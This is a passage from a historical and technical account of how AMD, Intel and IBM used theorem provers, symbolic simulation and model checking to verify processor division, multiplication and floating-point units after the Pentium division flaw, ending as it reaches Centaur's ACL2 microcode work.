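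They used ACL2, a theorem prover that Kaufmann and Moore had developed from an earlier one by Moore and Robert Boyer. Its language is a subset of Common Lisp, an ordinary programming language, so a user can run a description of a circuit as a program and also prove theorems about it. The user proposes a lemma, and ACL2 tries to prove it by simplification and, if necessary, induction. Once proved, the lemma can become a rule that ACL2 applies in later proofs. ACL2 proved one lemma about the reciprocal in a fifth of a second, but only because the user had already proved similar lemmas for the preceding lines. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998) write in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* that ACL2 is best thought of as a proof checker for a project of this size, which means that people have to find the argument themselves.

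The theorem applies to any two floating-point numbers with up to 64 bits of precision and 15-bit exponents, provided the divisor is not zero. It states that the program returns the exact quotient, rounded as the user requested, for six rounding modes and any precision up to 64 bits. The team also proved that every intermediate result fits in its register, which particularly interested AMD's designers.

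The proof first assumes that registers can hold numbers of any size and shows that the quotient is right. It then shows that no value exceeds the space available, so the real program gives the same answers as the idealised one.

The first part begins with the reciprocal table. The team proved that a table is accurate enough if every entry's error is below 3/512 at both ends of the range of divisors it covers. For example, the entry for divisors from 1 to 1 + 1/128 is 255/256, and multiplying it by the two ends of the range gives 0.9961 and 1.0039, both within 3/512 of 1. ACL2 checked the whole table in about a hundredth of a second. The Pentium's table needed the same kind of check, of every entry against a mathematical condition, though the condition was more complicated.

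Next, the proof shows that each digit's exponent is at least 23 lower than the previous digit's, so the digits barely overlap. After three digits, the exact quotient is their sum plus the remainder divided by *d*. The chip only approximates that last term, but the term is so small that the result of sticky rounding depends only on whether it is positive, negative or zero. The approximation always matches the exact value in this respect, so the rounded sum is the same with either.

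None of this is advanced mathematics, but ACL2 had no built-in theory of floating-point numbers, so the team had to develop one. In *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division*, Moore describes much of this material as "floating-point folklore". One lemma, about when sticky rounding may come before an addition, was especially hard to prove. The project needed more than 1,600 definitions and lemmas.

Only Moore worked on the proof full-time. Work began in June 1995 and ended in mid-August, nine weeks after CLI first saw the microcode. The proof revealed no bugs. AMD had hired CLI before manufacturing the chip, the K5, and began selling it in March 1996, about seven months after the proof was complete.

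### What the K5 proof assumed

The theorem is about the microcode and assumes that the circuits for addition, multiplication and rounding work. For special operands, such as infinities and the codes for invalid results, AMD relied on exhaustive testing instead of proof. The proof used a hand-translated ACL2 version of the microcode, and that version could have differed from the one in the chip.

Moore and colleagues report that they changed the formal description several times because it did not quite match the hardware. After each change Moore reran the proof, which took about two hours of computing, and none of the changes exposed a bug. Rerunning a proof by computer is considerably easier than checking one by hand, where a small change may force someone to reread everything.

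ACL2 itself could contain a mistake. It was written mostly in its own language, but by 1996 it had checked only about 15 percent of its source code. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they had exchanged the risk of an error in a handwritten proof for the risk that an error in the prover affected this proof. That is probably a good exchange, since other people's proofs also test the prover.

### The faults that later proofs found

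David Russinoff, a former CLI employee who had joined AMD, next tried to verify the K5's square-root microcode. According to Brock and colleagues, this time the attempt exposed a bug that testing had missed. Russinoff and Lynch corrected the code, and ACL2 then checked a proof of the new version. Russinoff (1999) confirms in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* that AMD changed the microcode as a result.

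Square roots posed an extra problem because ACL2 could handle fractions but not irrational numbers such as √2. Russinoff therefore stated the theorem without mentioning the root: if *l* and *h* are fractions with *l*² ≤ *b* ≤ *h*², then the chip's answer for the square root of *b* lies between the rounded values of *l* and *h*. Since *l* and *h* can be as close to the true root as one likes, this is equivalent to saying the chip rounds the root correctly.

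AMD's later K7 processor, sold as the Athlon, performed division and square roots directly in hardware, so the proof could no longer rest on the assumption that the arithmetic circuits worked. In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication*, Russinoff describes the design at register-transfer level, where the basic operations act on strings of bits, and proves that multiplication, division and square root meet the IEEE standard.

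The first attempts at this proof revealed two design flaws that had gone undetected in about 80 million tests. Both were in the logic of the multiplier, which the chip also used for division and square roots, but neither affected multiplication. One would have given wrong quotients and square roots for certain inputs. The other might have caused some square roots to round incorrectly, although Russinoff could not construct an example. AMD corrected both before it manufactured the chip.

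If the K7 had contained a flaw as rare as the Pentium's, which affected about one random division in 8.8 billion, 80 million random tests would have had only about a 0.9 percent chance of finding it.

The K7 proof also showed that the multiplier was wider than it needed to be. The designers had made it 76 bits wide, but Russinoff left the width as a variable in the proof and found that 75 bits were enough. The work took about 250 definitions, 3,000 lemmas and five months of Russinoff's time, half of it spent writing the argument out in ordinary mathematics and half checking it in ACL2.

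### From single proofs to a method

Brock and colleagues gave two reasons why companies were reluctant to use theorem provers. Design teams rarely included people with the necessary skills, and the provers could not read the files in which engineers wrote their designs. AMD had addressed the first problem, at least on a small scale, by hiring Russinoff. The second still affected the K7 proof. Engineers had translated an early model of the design from C into AMD's own hardware language, and Russinoff had separately translated the same model into ACL2. An error in either translation could have made the chip differ from the model used in the proof.

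Russinoff's answer was a program that translated AMD's hardware language directly into ACL2. AMD's language was simple enough to have a precise mathematical meaning, which helped. Russinoff (1999) presented the program at a workshop in March of that year, with a library of proved facts about bits and rounding and a simple multiplier as the example. Russinoff (2000) then applied the method to the Athlon's floating-point adder in *A Case Study in Formal Verification of Register-Transfer Logic with ACL2*.

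AMD later moved the method to Verilog, a standard hardware language. Russinoff reports in *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* that it was used on the floating-point units of a series of commercial processors. The translator works on the code from which the chip's gates are generated, so engineers no longer need a separate handwritten model, which might be out of date. The translator also converts the specification, which engineers write in a language close to Verilog.

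The library affected the effort required just as much. Much of the five months on the K7 had gone into general results about floating-point arithmetic, which later proofs could reuse. Other ACL2 users shared their work in the same way, and Oracle (2016) put the number of "books", ACL2's files of definitions and lemmas, at about 5,500.

AMD eventually used the method on SRT division itself. In *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider*, Russinoff proves that the integer divider in a processor code-named Llano is correct. The proof goes from the algorithm through more detailed models to the RTL, whereas earlier published proofs of SRT division stopped at the algorithm. A proof of this kind would have exposed the Pentium's bad cells whether the original table was wrong or a script had damaged it on the way into the RTL. Catching damage at a later stage would still have required a separate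 check of the gates or layout.

AMD used a base-8 version of SRT for both division and square roots in a later processor, Steamroller. *Computation and Formal Verification of SRT* (2013) gives procedures for calculating the lookup tables, all checked in ACL2. It also shows fatal flaws in similar results that specialists had published without having a computer check the reasoning.

ACL2 never spread to most of AMD's verification work. In the 2015 slides *Formal Verif. At AMD.. then and now.. ACL2 or not*, Sumners says AMD had used ACL2 mainly for floating-point units. AMD's engineers had mostly tried commercial model checkers on cache controllers and the circuits that connect a processor to memory. Sumners lists several people who had worked on formal verification and left, and describes the current effort as "just Rob", meaning Sumners. This suggests that the specialist group had become very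 small, though the remark may be partly a joke, and design teams elsewhere in AMD could have run commercial tools themselves. By 2019, when Russinoff published *Formal Specification and Verification of Floating-Point RTL with ACL2*, he was working at Arm, another processor company.

Sumners still did a different kind of work from the arithmetic proofs, using model checkers on individual blocks of RTL. He found that the hardest part was describing what inputs a block could receive from the rest of the chip. If the description allows impossible inputs, the checker reports false errors, and if it excludes possible ones, the checker can miss real errors. This is much less of a problem for a divider, because its inputs are just two numbers and a rounding mode. AMD had also begun to use ACL2 again, this time to specify and verify the rules by which parts of a chip exchange messages. No comparable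 overview of formal verification at AMD seems to have appeared since, so outsiders would find it hard to judge how the balance between these kinds of work has changed.

### How much AMD's proofs owed to Intel's recall

Brock and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of a connection between the Pentium flaw and AMD's decision to seek a proof. They write that the flaw was in the headlines in the spring of 1995, and that AMD still had time to re-examine its division algorithm because it had not yet manufactured the K5. AMD hired CLI about four months after Intel announced its $475 million charge, which fits this account. Kaufmann and Moore took part in the project and knew the circumstances, but they were also contractors with an interest in the demand for proofs, and they do not quote anyone at AMD who made the decision.

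Lynch's biography in the 1998 paper gives 1994 as the date of both the K5's numerical microcode and a verification strategy that included "proofs (manual and automated)" alongside conventional testing. The Pentium flaw became public in November of that year, so AMD may well have planned to use proofs before it knew of Intel's problem. The paper also gives a technical reason for the project. The K5's quotient digits varied in precision, so the standard theory of SRT division did not cover its algorithm, and AMD needed to know whether the algorithm still rounded correctly.

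Motorola turned to CLI without a recall to prompt it. By 1996 CLI had spent 31 months on a Motorola signal-processing chip called the CAP, so the project must have started before the Pentium flaw became public. The CAP was extremely complicated to program, and a single instruction could change more than 100 registers. Bishop Brock of CLI spent 15 months on a formal model of the chip, and comparing it with Motorola's own model exposed some bugs in the design. He spent another 11 months on reusable lemmas and on proving when programmers could ignore the chip's pipeline, its overlapping execution of instructions. After that, proving two programs for the chip correct took about a month each.

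Intel's recall therefore probably affected when AMD commissioned its first computer-checked proof, and perhaps whether it hired outsiders, more than whether it used proof at all. The recall explains even less about why AMD continued. The K5 division proof that followed the publicity found no faults, but the square-root and K7 proofs found three that testing had missed. Those faults in its own designs were probably a stronger reason for AMD to pay for more proofs than a competitor's loss several years earlier.

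## Formal verification at Intel after the recall

According to *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), Intel and an industry research consortium funded university research on formal verification before the recall. From 1990 to 1994 they supported work by Clarke, Bryant and Seger, including work on STE. In early 1995, just after the recall, Intel set up its own research group. Its first recruits included O'Leary, who had verified a square-root unit with Leeser, and Zhao, who had worked with Clarke and German on their proof of SRT division. Seger, who had developed STE with Bryant, came as a visitor and then joined the staff.

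The timing suggests that the recall led Intel to bring this research in-house, and Intel's staff made the same connection. Harrison (2001), in *Formal verification of floating-point algorithms*, mentions the division flaw and writes that Intel "therefore" uses formal verification to improve its algorithms. McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, reports that Intel's managers said "don't ever let this happen again", but his account is second-hand and he was a blogger at a company that sells verification tools.

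### The Pentium Pro and the 1997 flag erratum

The group's first target was the floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, the successor to the Pentium. Kaivola and colleagues describe the work as essentially a one-off research project, which showed that such proofs were feasible on an industrial design. The researchers used STE together with a "word-level" model checker. An ordinary BDD describes a single output bit, but the diagrams in a word-level checker can represent whole numbers, so the output can be specified directly as *A* + *B*. During 1995 and 1996 the group proved properties of individual blocks within the unit.

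In the spring of 1997 two outsiders found a fault that this work had not caught. A programmer who gave only the name Dan was converting some Fortran tests by William Kahan, a Berkeley professor, into C. Compilers could interpret an AND in one line of the Fortran in two ways, one of which could hide the fault. Dan used the other in his C version, and the Pentium Pro failed the test. On 11 April he asked Robert Collins, a consultant on Intel-compatible processors, to check the result. Collins confirmed it on a Pentium Pro and on a Pentium II that he had bought over the counter before its official launch. The 486, the Pentium and AMD's K6 passed.

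Collins named the fault Dan-0411, while Intel called it the flag erratum. His article *Inside the Pentium II Math Bug* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1997) explains that it affects FIST, the instruction that stores a floating-point number as an integer. If a number is too large for the integer format, the processor should set a flag for an invalid operation. For some large negative numbers, the Pentium Pro set only the flag for an inexact result, which programmers usually ignore. The conversion fault that Intel left in the original Pentium was a different fault in the same instruction.

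Programs can choose whether such errors interrupt them. With interruptions off, the processor still stored the correct value and only the flag was wrong. With interruptions on, the processor failed to interrupt the program and wrote a value to memory when it should have written nothing. One form of the instruction also discarded the original number, so the program could not recover it.

The failing numbers lie in two narrow ranges, just beyond −2^95 for 32-bit integers and −2^111 for 16-bit integers. In the original report, which Farber (1997) forwarded to a mailing list as *Pentium II Math Bug?*, Collins estimates that a random 80-bit pattern has a one in 8.6 billion chance of failing in the 16-bit case and a one in 563 trillion chance in the 32-bit case. The 16-bit rate is almost the same as the Pentium's failure rate for random divisions. Collins found no mention of the fault in the errata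 lists that Intel had begun to publish after the division flaw.

According to O'Leary's timeline, the group proved properties of separate blocks in 1995 and 1996, the erratum came to light in 1997, and the group verified the complete floating-point unit in 1997 and 1998. The earlier proofs therefore missed the fault, and the complete proof came too late to prevent it. O'Leary does not explain why the earlier proofs missed it, but one likely reason is that a flag depends on how a whole instruction behaves, so it can be wrong even if each block meets its own specification. The complete proof compared the unit with high-level specifications, and a theorem prover checked that the results for the blocks fitted together. The erratum may have prompted that work, but the dates alone are not enough to establish this.

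### The Pentium 4 brings proof into product development

The engineers developing the Pentium 4, which went on sale in November 2000, did the proofs themselves. They decided early that verifying the entire chip, with its 42 million transistors, was far beyond the available tools, so they concentrated on the floating-point units and the instruction decoder, because faults in both areas had escaped into earlier Intel chips.

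By tape-out in December 1999 the team had over 10,000 proofs, which it reran as the RTL changed. The project had logged 7,855 logic faults by then:

| How the team found the fault | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating one large block of the chip | 3,411 | 43% |
| Simulating the full chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| Reading the code | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal verification, equivalence checking and minor methods | 492 | 6% |

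Formal verification found over 100 of the 492, and these made up a little more than 1 percent of all the faults. The team believed that about 20 of them would have escaped every other check before manufacture. The total is a poor measure of what proof contributed, because most faults are simple. Slips such as typing errors and careless copying were the largest single category in Intel's study of causes, and ordinary tests find many of them quickly. Kaivola and Kohatsu argue in *Proof Engineering in the Large* that the value of formal verification lies in finding the subtle faults that remain.

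By tape-out, several thousand computers had simulated about 238 billion clock cycles, which a 1 GHz processor completes in about four minutes.

In *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* (2003), Schubert gave somewhat different figures of about 14,000 specifications and 18 critical faults. The larger number of specifications may reflect a different way of counting, since engineers often had to break one property into many smaller specifications. The 18 faults are consistent with the earlier "about 20". Experts on the project thought these faults would probably have survived until after manufacture without the proofs. Both fault counts depend on Intel's own judgement of what other tests would have missed.

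Some of the critical faults were outside arithmetic. In one, the decoder calculated the wrong length for an illegal instruction in a particular position. In another, a cache that held decoded instructions lost valid data, which could stall the processor forever. Schubert also describes a deadlock that took 21 clock cycles to develop and involved logic written by several designers. By 2003 nobody had found a design error in any part of the chip that the team had formally verified.

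### A multiplier fault that random tests would not find

Two of the faults were in floating-point arithmetic. In one, an adder produced a carry when it shouldn't have. The other was in the multiplier's sticky bit, which records whether the chip has cut off any 1s. When set to round up, the chip needs this bit to determine whether to move to the next number.

The multiplier handled operands of 68 bits. The fault occurred when they had the forms

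*X* · 2^(*i*+15) + 2^*i* and *Y* · 2^(*j*+15) + 2^*j*, with *i* + *j* = 54,

where *X* and *Y* are any whole numbers that fit. In other words, each operand has at least 14 zeros just above its lowest 1, and the positions of the two lowest 1s add up to 54. The product is

2^54 · (1 + 2^15 · (*X* + *Y* + 2^15 · *XY*)).

Bit 54 is therefore the only 1 among the lowest 69 bits of the product, so it can be the only evidence that the chip has cut anything off.

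If the top bit of each operand stands for 1, both operands could be 1 + 2^−40. Their exact product is 1 + 2^−39 + 2^−80. The chip's most precise format has steps of 2^−63 just above 1, so the result can't include the 2^−80 term. When rounding up, the chip should return 1 + 2^−39 + 2^−63, but if the sticky bit is wrongly 0, the chip treats the product as exact and returns 1 + 2^−39.

Intel estimated that random operands would trigger the fault about once in 5 × 10^20 multiplications, nearly 60 billion times less often than the Pentium's division error. A 1.5 GHz processor doing one multiplication per clock cycle would run for more than 10,000 years, on average, before the fault occurred. Symbolic simulation covers all operand pairs, including the rare ones that trigger the fault.

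The Pentium 4 team wrote that either arithmetic fault could have led to a recall like the one in 1994. This seems doubtful for the multiplier fault, which affected only the last bit of the result, in a rounding mode that few programs use. Intel also did not recall any chips for the flag erratum, which was another departure from the arithmetic standard. The multiplier fault would probably have appeared more often than the estimate suggests, though, because real data contain more tidy numbers like 1 + 2^−40 than random data do.

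### How a multiplication proof fits together

Intel's engineers wrote most of their arithmetic proofs in Forte, a system that grew out of Seger's earlier program, Voss. Seger, Jones and colleagues explain in *An Industrially Effective Environment for Formal Hardware Verification* that Forte joins STE and a theorem prover through a single programming language. An engineer can write a specification in that language, simulate the circuit symbolically, and reason about the results.

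Multiplication needs both tools because, as Bryant proved in 1991, BDDs for a complete multiplier are too large. O'Leary shows how to divide up the proof for a circuit that calculates *R* = *A* × *B* + *C*. The circuit first rewrites *B* as a series of small digits *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on. In base 4 these can run from −2 to 2, like the Pentium's quotient digits. It multiplies *A* by each digit to get the partial products *p*₀, *p*₁ and so on, adds them to get *P*, and then adds *C*. STE checks each stage separately, for all inputs:

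| Stage | What STE proves | Example: 13 × 7 + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite *B* | *B* = *b*₀ + 4*b*₁ + 16*b*₂ + … | 7 = −1 + 4 × 2 |
| Multiply *A* by each digit | *p*ₙ = *A* × *b*ₙ | −13 and 26 |
| Add the partial products | *P* = *p*₀ + 4*p*₁ + 16*p*₂ + … | −13 + 4 × 26 = 91 |
| Add *C* | *R* = *P* + *C* | 91 + 5 = 96 |

The theorem prover then combines the four results. It replaces each *p*ₙ in the sum with *A* × *b*ₙ and factors out *A*, which gives *R* = *A* × (*b*₀ + 4*b*₁ + 16*b*₂ + …) + *C*. The expression in brackets is *B*, so *R* = *A* × *B* + *C*. This is simple algebra, but proving it with BDDs would mean working bit by bit. The prover also links bits to numbers, for example with a theorem that the specification's bit-by-bit adder correctly adds whole numbers of any length.

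Some stages are still too large for a single STE run. With floating-point numbers, for example, the circuit has to shift *C* or the product to line up their digits before adding them. A BDD tends to stay small if its order keeps bits that meet in the adder close together, but which bits meet depends on the shift. Engineers therefore split the problem into cases by the size of the shift and choose a suitable order for each. In *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design*, Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2001) used several hundred cases to verify a floating-point adder. They confirmed that the cases covered every legal input by joining the conditions for all the cases with OR and checking that the result was always true for those inputs.

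Engineers using STE also have to assume that the multiplier is in a normal internal state when the operation starts. They justify this with an inductive invariant, a condition that holds after reset and that every clock tick preserves. The condition they need often isn't preserved on its own, because it depends on other parts of the circuit, so they add conditions about those parts until every clock tick preserves the whole set.

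Other assumptions in the multiplier proof concerned signals from the rest of the chip. Proving these would have meant verifying the neighbouring blocks too, so Intel checked them automatically during full-chip simulation instead, and even a finished proof depended partly on testing. A violation in simulation meant that either the assumption or the design was wrong.

For a floating-point multiplier, the last step is to prove that the output is the exact product correctly rounded. The proof can expose mistakes in the specification as well as in the circuit. Kaivola and Kohatsu report that the theorem prover revealed a gap in their rounding specification that people had long overlooked despite close scrutiny.

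Intel later made this kind of proof easier to repeat. *Relational STE and Theorem Proving for Formal Verification of Industrial Circuit Designs*, by O'Leary, Kaivola and Melham, describes a general framework that non-experts could use to verify integer multipliers and that was widely used at Intel by 2013.

### The Pentium 4's divider

The Pentium 4 still used SRT division, although in base 2 instead of base 4. A printout of the divider's RTL was about an inch thick. The circuit repeats the same step many times, so Kaivola and Kohatsu needed an invariant for the numbers as well as for the control logic. They explain it with ordinary long division in binary. If *N* is the dividend, *D* the divisor, *Q* the quotient so far and *R* the remainder after *i* steps, then

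*N* = *Q* × *D* + *R* / 2^*i*, with *R* less than 2*D*.

At the start *Q* is 0 and *R* is *N*, so the equation holds. A step with quotient digit *q* adds *q* / 2^*i* to *Q* and replaces *R* with 2(*R* − *qD*). The change to *Q* adds *qD* / 2^*i* to the right-hand side and the change to *R* subtracts the same amount, so the equation still holds. As *i* grows, the remainder term shrinks towards zero and *Q* approaches *N* / *D*.

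STE could not check the equation directly because it contains the product *Q* × *D*. Instead, STE checked that the circuit performed each step correctly, and the theorem prover showed that correct steps preserve the equation. Like AMD's later proof of the Llano divider, this proof extended to the RTL.

Kaivola and Kohatsu's first division proof took about 15,000 lines, 85 percent of them for theorem proving. The divider supported about twenty operations, and they had expected the proofs for the others to follow easily. But the first proof included details specific to its operation, and copying and adjusting it for each of the others would have produced about 300,000 lines. They reorganised the proofs so that the operations could share most of their arguments, which reduced the total to about 45,000 lines. They spent more time rewriting proofs than writing the original versions.

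The whole job took about two and a half person-years and, like AMD's division proof for the K5, found no faults at first. But when Intel reused the proofs on a follow-on chip, they exposed a few tricky faults caused by parallel operations interfering with each other.

### Software division on Itanium

Intel's Itanium processors have no instruction that performs a complete division. One instruction gives an approximate reciprocal, and software calculates the quotient from it, much as the K5's microcode did. John Harrison verified this software in HOL Light, a theorem prover in the same family as Gordon's HOL. *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic*, an Intel presentation, describes this work as pure theorem proving, in contrast to the mixture of methods used on the Pentium 4.

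Harrison (1999) points out in *Formal verification of IA-64 division & square root software* that it is easy to get close to the right quotient but hard to round exactly as the IEEE standard requires and to set all the flags correctly.

Itanium's multiply-add instruction helps because it calculates *x* × *y* + *z* and rounds only once. Suppose a decimal machine with three-digit numbers has to divide 2 by 3. It approximates the reciprocal of 3 as 0.333, which gives a first quotient of 0.666. A multiply-add then finds the remainder exactly, 2 − 3 × 0.666 = 0.002. A second multiply-add adds the remainder times the reciprocal to the first quotient, which gives 0.666666 and rounds to 0.667. This is correct, but a proof has to show that no pair of operands gives a result on the wrong side of a rounding boundary.

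Harrison assumed that the hardware's basic operations were correct, so these proofs covered a different level from the STE proofs. A faulty multiply-add circuit could still have made a verified division program give wrong answers. Putting division in software did have an advantage if a mistake got through, because hardware errors often cannot be patched, as Harrison (2007) notes in *Floating-Point Verification*.

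### From Core 2 to Core i7

Until the mid-2000s, Intel used proof in addition to testing. Project teams hesitated to rely more on proof, partly because tests found most faults first. This began to change with the Core 2. Kaivola and colleagues report that engineers extended formal verification to almost all the data-processing circuits in its execution cluster, the large block that carries out a processor's calculations. For the first time, one team handled both proof and simulation, and it reduced testing where proofs covered the same circuits.

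On the Core i7, which followed in 2008, formal verification became the main way Intel checked the whole execution cluster. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 microinstructions, the simple steps that a processor breaks a program's instructions into. Intel initially planned separate proof and testing teams, but it wound down the testing during development because proof had worked well on earlier chips. Engineers still simulated the cluster to check basic functions and ran a moderate number of stress tests. They dropped coverage-driven testing, which steers random tests towards a list of likely trouble spots.

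The team had to verify the control logic as well as the arithmetic. The invariant for the control logic grew to about 800 parts, largely because the chip saved power by stopping the clock in idle circuits, so assumptions that would obviously hold if every circuit kept running needed their own proofs. The team reran a selection of proofs on the latest RTL every night and all of them every week. This took only a fraction of the computing that simulation would normally have used.

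The work took about twenty person-years. Five to eight people worked on it at any one time, about the size of an ordinary testing team for such a cluster or slightly larger. The effort averaged less than two working days per microinstruction, whereas verifying the Pentium 4's divider had taken about six weeks per operation. The comparison is rough because many microinstructions are much simpler than division, but the Core i7 team also started with years of experience and reusable proofs.

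Three faults in the cluster got past the proofs and into the first silicon. Full-chip simulation caught two others before manufacture.

| Fault | When Intel found it | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing negative infinity produced a wrong signal when the data came straight from another unit | After manufacture | The specification did not say what the signal should be |
| When two threads updated a setting at once, both received the same value | After manufacture | The team had not yet verified this logic at tape-out |
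| Certain memory operations reported the wrong type of error | After manufacture | The cluster followed its protocol for working with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong |
| A floating-point operation set the precision flag when it should not have | Before manufacture | The RTL and the specification both came from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change |
| Reading a stored constant corrupted the flags of the next comparison | Before manufacture | The team had not yet verified this logic |

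In three of the five cases the team had used a wrong specification, and in the other two it had not finished the verification. None came from an error in the proof tools. Kaivola and colleagues think that automatically comparing the specifications with the reference model used in simulation would probably have exposed at least two of the three specification errors.

Fewer faults escaped from the Core i7's execution cluster than from any other cluster on the chip. This is encouraging, but the comparison was not controlled. The inputs and outputs of arithmetic are unusually easy to specify, and Intel had focused its proof work on this cluster for a decade. Intel still relied on simulation for the memory cluster, which had been the largest source of hardware faults on both the Pentium Pro and the Pentium 4. The result therefore shows that proof could replace most testing in a suitable part of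 a processor, with about the same staffing.

### Reuse and the cost of later proofs

The first proof of a circuit takes a lot of work, so Intel tried to make proofs reusable. Jones and colleagues kept the names and timing of a circuit's signals in a separate layer of the code. If a designer renamed a signal or moved a result to a later clock cycle, an engineer usually had to change only that layer. In some cases, reuse reduced the effort on later designs by up to 80 percent.

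Schubert gives another example from the Pentium 4's memory unit, where engineers had to prove that the chip clears cancelled microinstructions from a set of registers. The original proof took about 12 person-quarters, or three years of one person's work. The proof for the first follow-on chip took 5 person-quarters, and the proof for the next took 1.5, even though the logic had changed again.

Reuse cannot explain all of this fall, because much of the drop from 12 to 5 came from a better tool. The original proof broke the problem into many small pieces, which made it impractical to adapt to the more complicated logic in the follow-on chips. Intel switched to generalized STE, a new version of the method that can prove properties over an unlimited number of clock ticks. The later drop from 5 to 1.5 is better evidence for reuse, although it is only one example and the engineers had also gained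 experience.

The results on the Pentium 4 gave Intel a reason to continue formal verification besides the 1994 recall, but the recall remained part of the argument for funding it. O'Leary cites a 2003 estimate that a similar flaw could by then cost $12 billion, because Intel was selling so many more chips.

### Intel's practice since 2015

By 2015 Intel routinely used the approach it had tried on the Core i7. Seger writes in *Formal Hardware Verification* (2015) that Intel formally verified all of the more than 3,000 microinstructions in its execution clusters, including their control logic and power-saving circuits. Proof was the main way of checking these clusters before manufacture. Equivalence checking was much more widespread. Engineers ran it on the entire design before tape-out, and the tools were simple enough for every designer to use.

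O'Leary gives similar figures for January 2016: more than 3,500 microinstructions and over a million lines of specifications and proof scripts. Intel was applying the method to tens of designs at once, covering nearly all the arithmetic circuits in its processors and graphics hardware. Many of the proofs were descended from those for the Pentium 4.

Verification had also extended to instructions that only have to return an approximate answer, such as a reciprocal within a stated relative error. Each input to such an instruction has many acceptable outputs. In *Verifying Relative Error Bounds using Symbolic Simulation*, Bingham and Leslie-Hurd first prove that the error limit follows from several inequalities between integers, which BDDs can then check.

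Outside arithmetic, Intel used other formal methods more selectively. Engineers checked early protocol designs with model checkers and used SAT solvers to search many blocks for faults within a limited number of clock cycles. McLellan notes that the question of whether processors leak secret data drew attention only after a second shock, the discovery of the Spectre flaws.

Most of these accounts come from engineers who built or used Intel's proof tools, and the most recent detailed ones date from 2015 and 2016. The engineers are fairly frank about the difficulties, though. Seger warns that control logic is still hard to specify accurately, that the first proof of a design takes a lot of specialist knowledge, and that proofs that follow a circuit's structure break easily when designers change it. On one project, designers changed 250,000 of about 3.5 million lines of RTL in a single week.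 Seger adds that designs were growing faster than the tools' capacity to verify them.

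## IBM, Centaur and Arm: adoption without a recall

IBM, Centaur and Arm all came to rely on proof for parts of their processors, although none of them had a loss comparable to Intel's $475 million. IBM started before Intel's recall. If companies took up formal verification because of their own expensive failures, these three should have started later or done less.

### IBM's first model checker

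IBM knew the Pentium flaw well, since it sold Pentium computers and published its own study of the error rate. But it was using model checking before the flaw became public in 1994. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues report in *RuleBase* that IBM's research laboratory in Haifa had used the model checker of that name on real designs since 1993.

The laboratory wanted ordinary designers to be able to use RuleBase. Designers wrote properties in a language called Sugar, which could express rules such as "if a high-priority device makes a request, the next grant must go to that device". They also described which input sequences the rest of the system could produce. RuleBase then removed the parts of the design that could not affect the property and searched the reachable states of the rest. It could handle designs with up to a few thousand bits of state before this reduction, or about 300 after it.

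A property can also pass trivially, because the situation it covers never arises. Suppose a property says what must happen when a cancellation follows a request, but the description of the inputs accidentally rules out cancellations. RuleBase warned users about such cases, and for other properties it tried to produce a sample run that exercised the property.

RuleBase found nearly 200 faults, including several deadlocks, in five chips that connected different kinds of bus. Three of the chips worked fully at first silicon and the other two after one respin. The tool found nearly 70 more faults in a bus interface for an x86 processor and about as many in a cache for a PowerPC processor.

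Baumgartner (2011), in *Hardware Verification Foundations*, estimates that formal verification saved early IBM chips about one manufacturing run each. Baumgartner developed verification tools at IBM, so the estimate is not independent. The formal verification teams were often a tenth the size of the simulation teams, and they moved between the most critical blocks, sometimes after a late fault appeared. They skipped some units because an engineer could spend weeks preparing a model and then find it was too large for the tool.

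### From side activity to routine work on POWER7

IBM first tried formal verification on its main server processors in 1996, with the POWER3. It remained a side activity for specialists until the POWER7, an eight-core processor. Paruthi writes in *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification* that an analysis of faults on past projects led to a mandate to use formal verification more extensively. The teams that simulated each unit now also planned its formal verification, and many designers ran the tools on their own code before handing it over.

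Proof and simulation used the same model of the chip and the same assertions, which are statements that must always hold. For example, a block may rely on its neighbour never sending a request while the block is busy. In a proof about the block, the tool assumes this and ignores input sequences that violate it. In a simulation of the larger unit, the same assertion is checked, and an error is reported if the neighbour violates it. Intel had similarly tested assumptions in simulation on the Pentium 4.

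IBM also used semi-formal verification, in which random simulation takes the design deep into its state space and a tool then searches exhaustively for faults near the states reached. This method can find faults in designs too large for a proof, but it cannot show that none remain.

IBM's verification of its floating-point unit is a good example of a full proof. The unit's main operation, *A* × *B* + *C*, took about 15,000 lines of hardware code. Engineers wrote a simple version in fewer than 700 lines and proved that the two gave the same results. They verified the multiplier separately and split the rest of the problem into cases, based on the difference between the exponents of the product and *C* and the number of leading zeros in the result. Adapting the method to a new floating-point unit took about a week. Baumgartner reports that in one case it exposed a wrong result after engineers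 had already simulated billions of patterns. The proof covered only one instruction in an otherwise empty unit, so the engineers had to check interactions between instructions separately.

Other proofs on the POWER7 covered error-correcting codes, the logic that chooses which cache entry to replace, and the logic that shares a resource between competing requests. Designers could also use sequential equivalence checking, available at IBM since about 2004. Unlike ordinary equivalence checking, it does not require the two versions of a design to have matching memory bits, so a designer can move or add memory bits to improve speed or power consumption and then prove that the outputs are still the same. This avoided many lengthy simulation runs.

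IBM used formal methods to find hundreds of faults in the POWER7, and Paruthi describes the methods as central to verifying large parts of the design. A year later, Baumgartner still called simulation the industry's primary "work-horse", because formal tools could not handle large units or whole chips.

IBM also used these tools to diagnose known failures. In one case, a processor had stopped fetching instructions. A model checker showed that the fetch logic could hang, but only with inputs that the designers thought were impossible. Engineers used clues from further searches to reproduce the complete failure, which depended on events coinciding within a single clock cycle. They then built a simplified model of the system and used it to verify a hardware fix and a software workaround.

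### Centaur joins microcode to hardware

Centaur Technology, a small x86 processor designer in Austin, Texas, used ACL2, the theorem prover AMD had used for its own proofs. AMD's proof of division on the K5 covered the microcode but assumed that the circuits beneath it worked. Centaur's engineers connected the two levels. In *Microcode Verification*, Davis, Slobodova and Swords wrote that they believed they were the first to do so on a design of industrial size.

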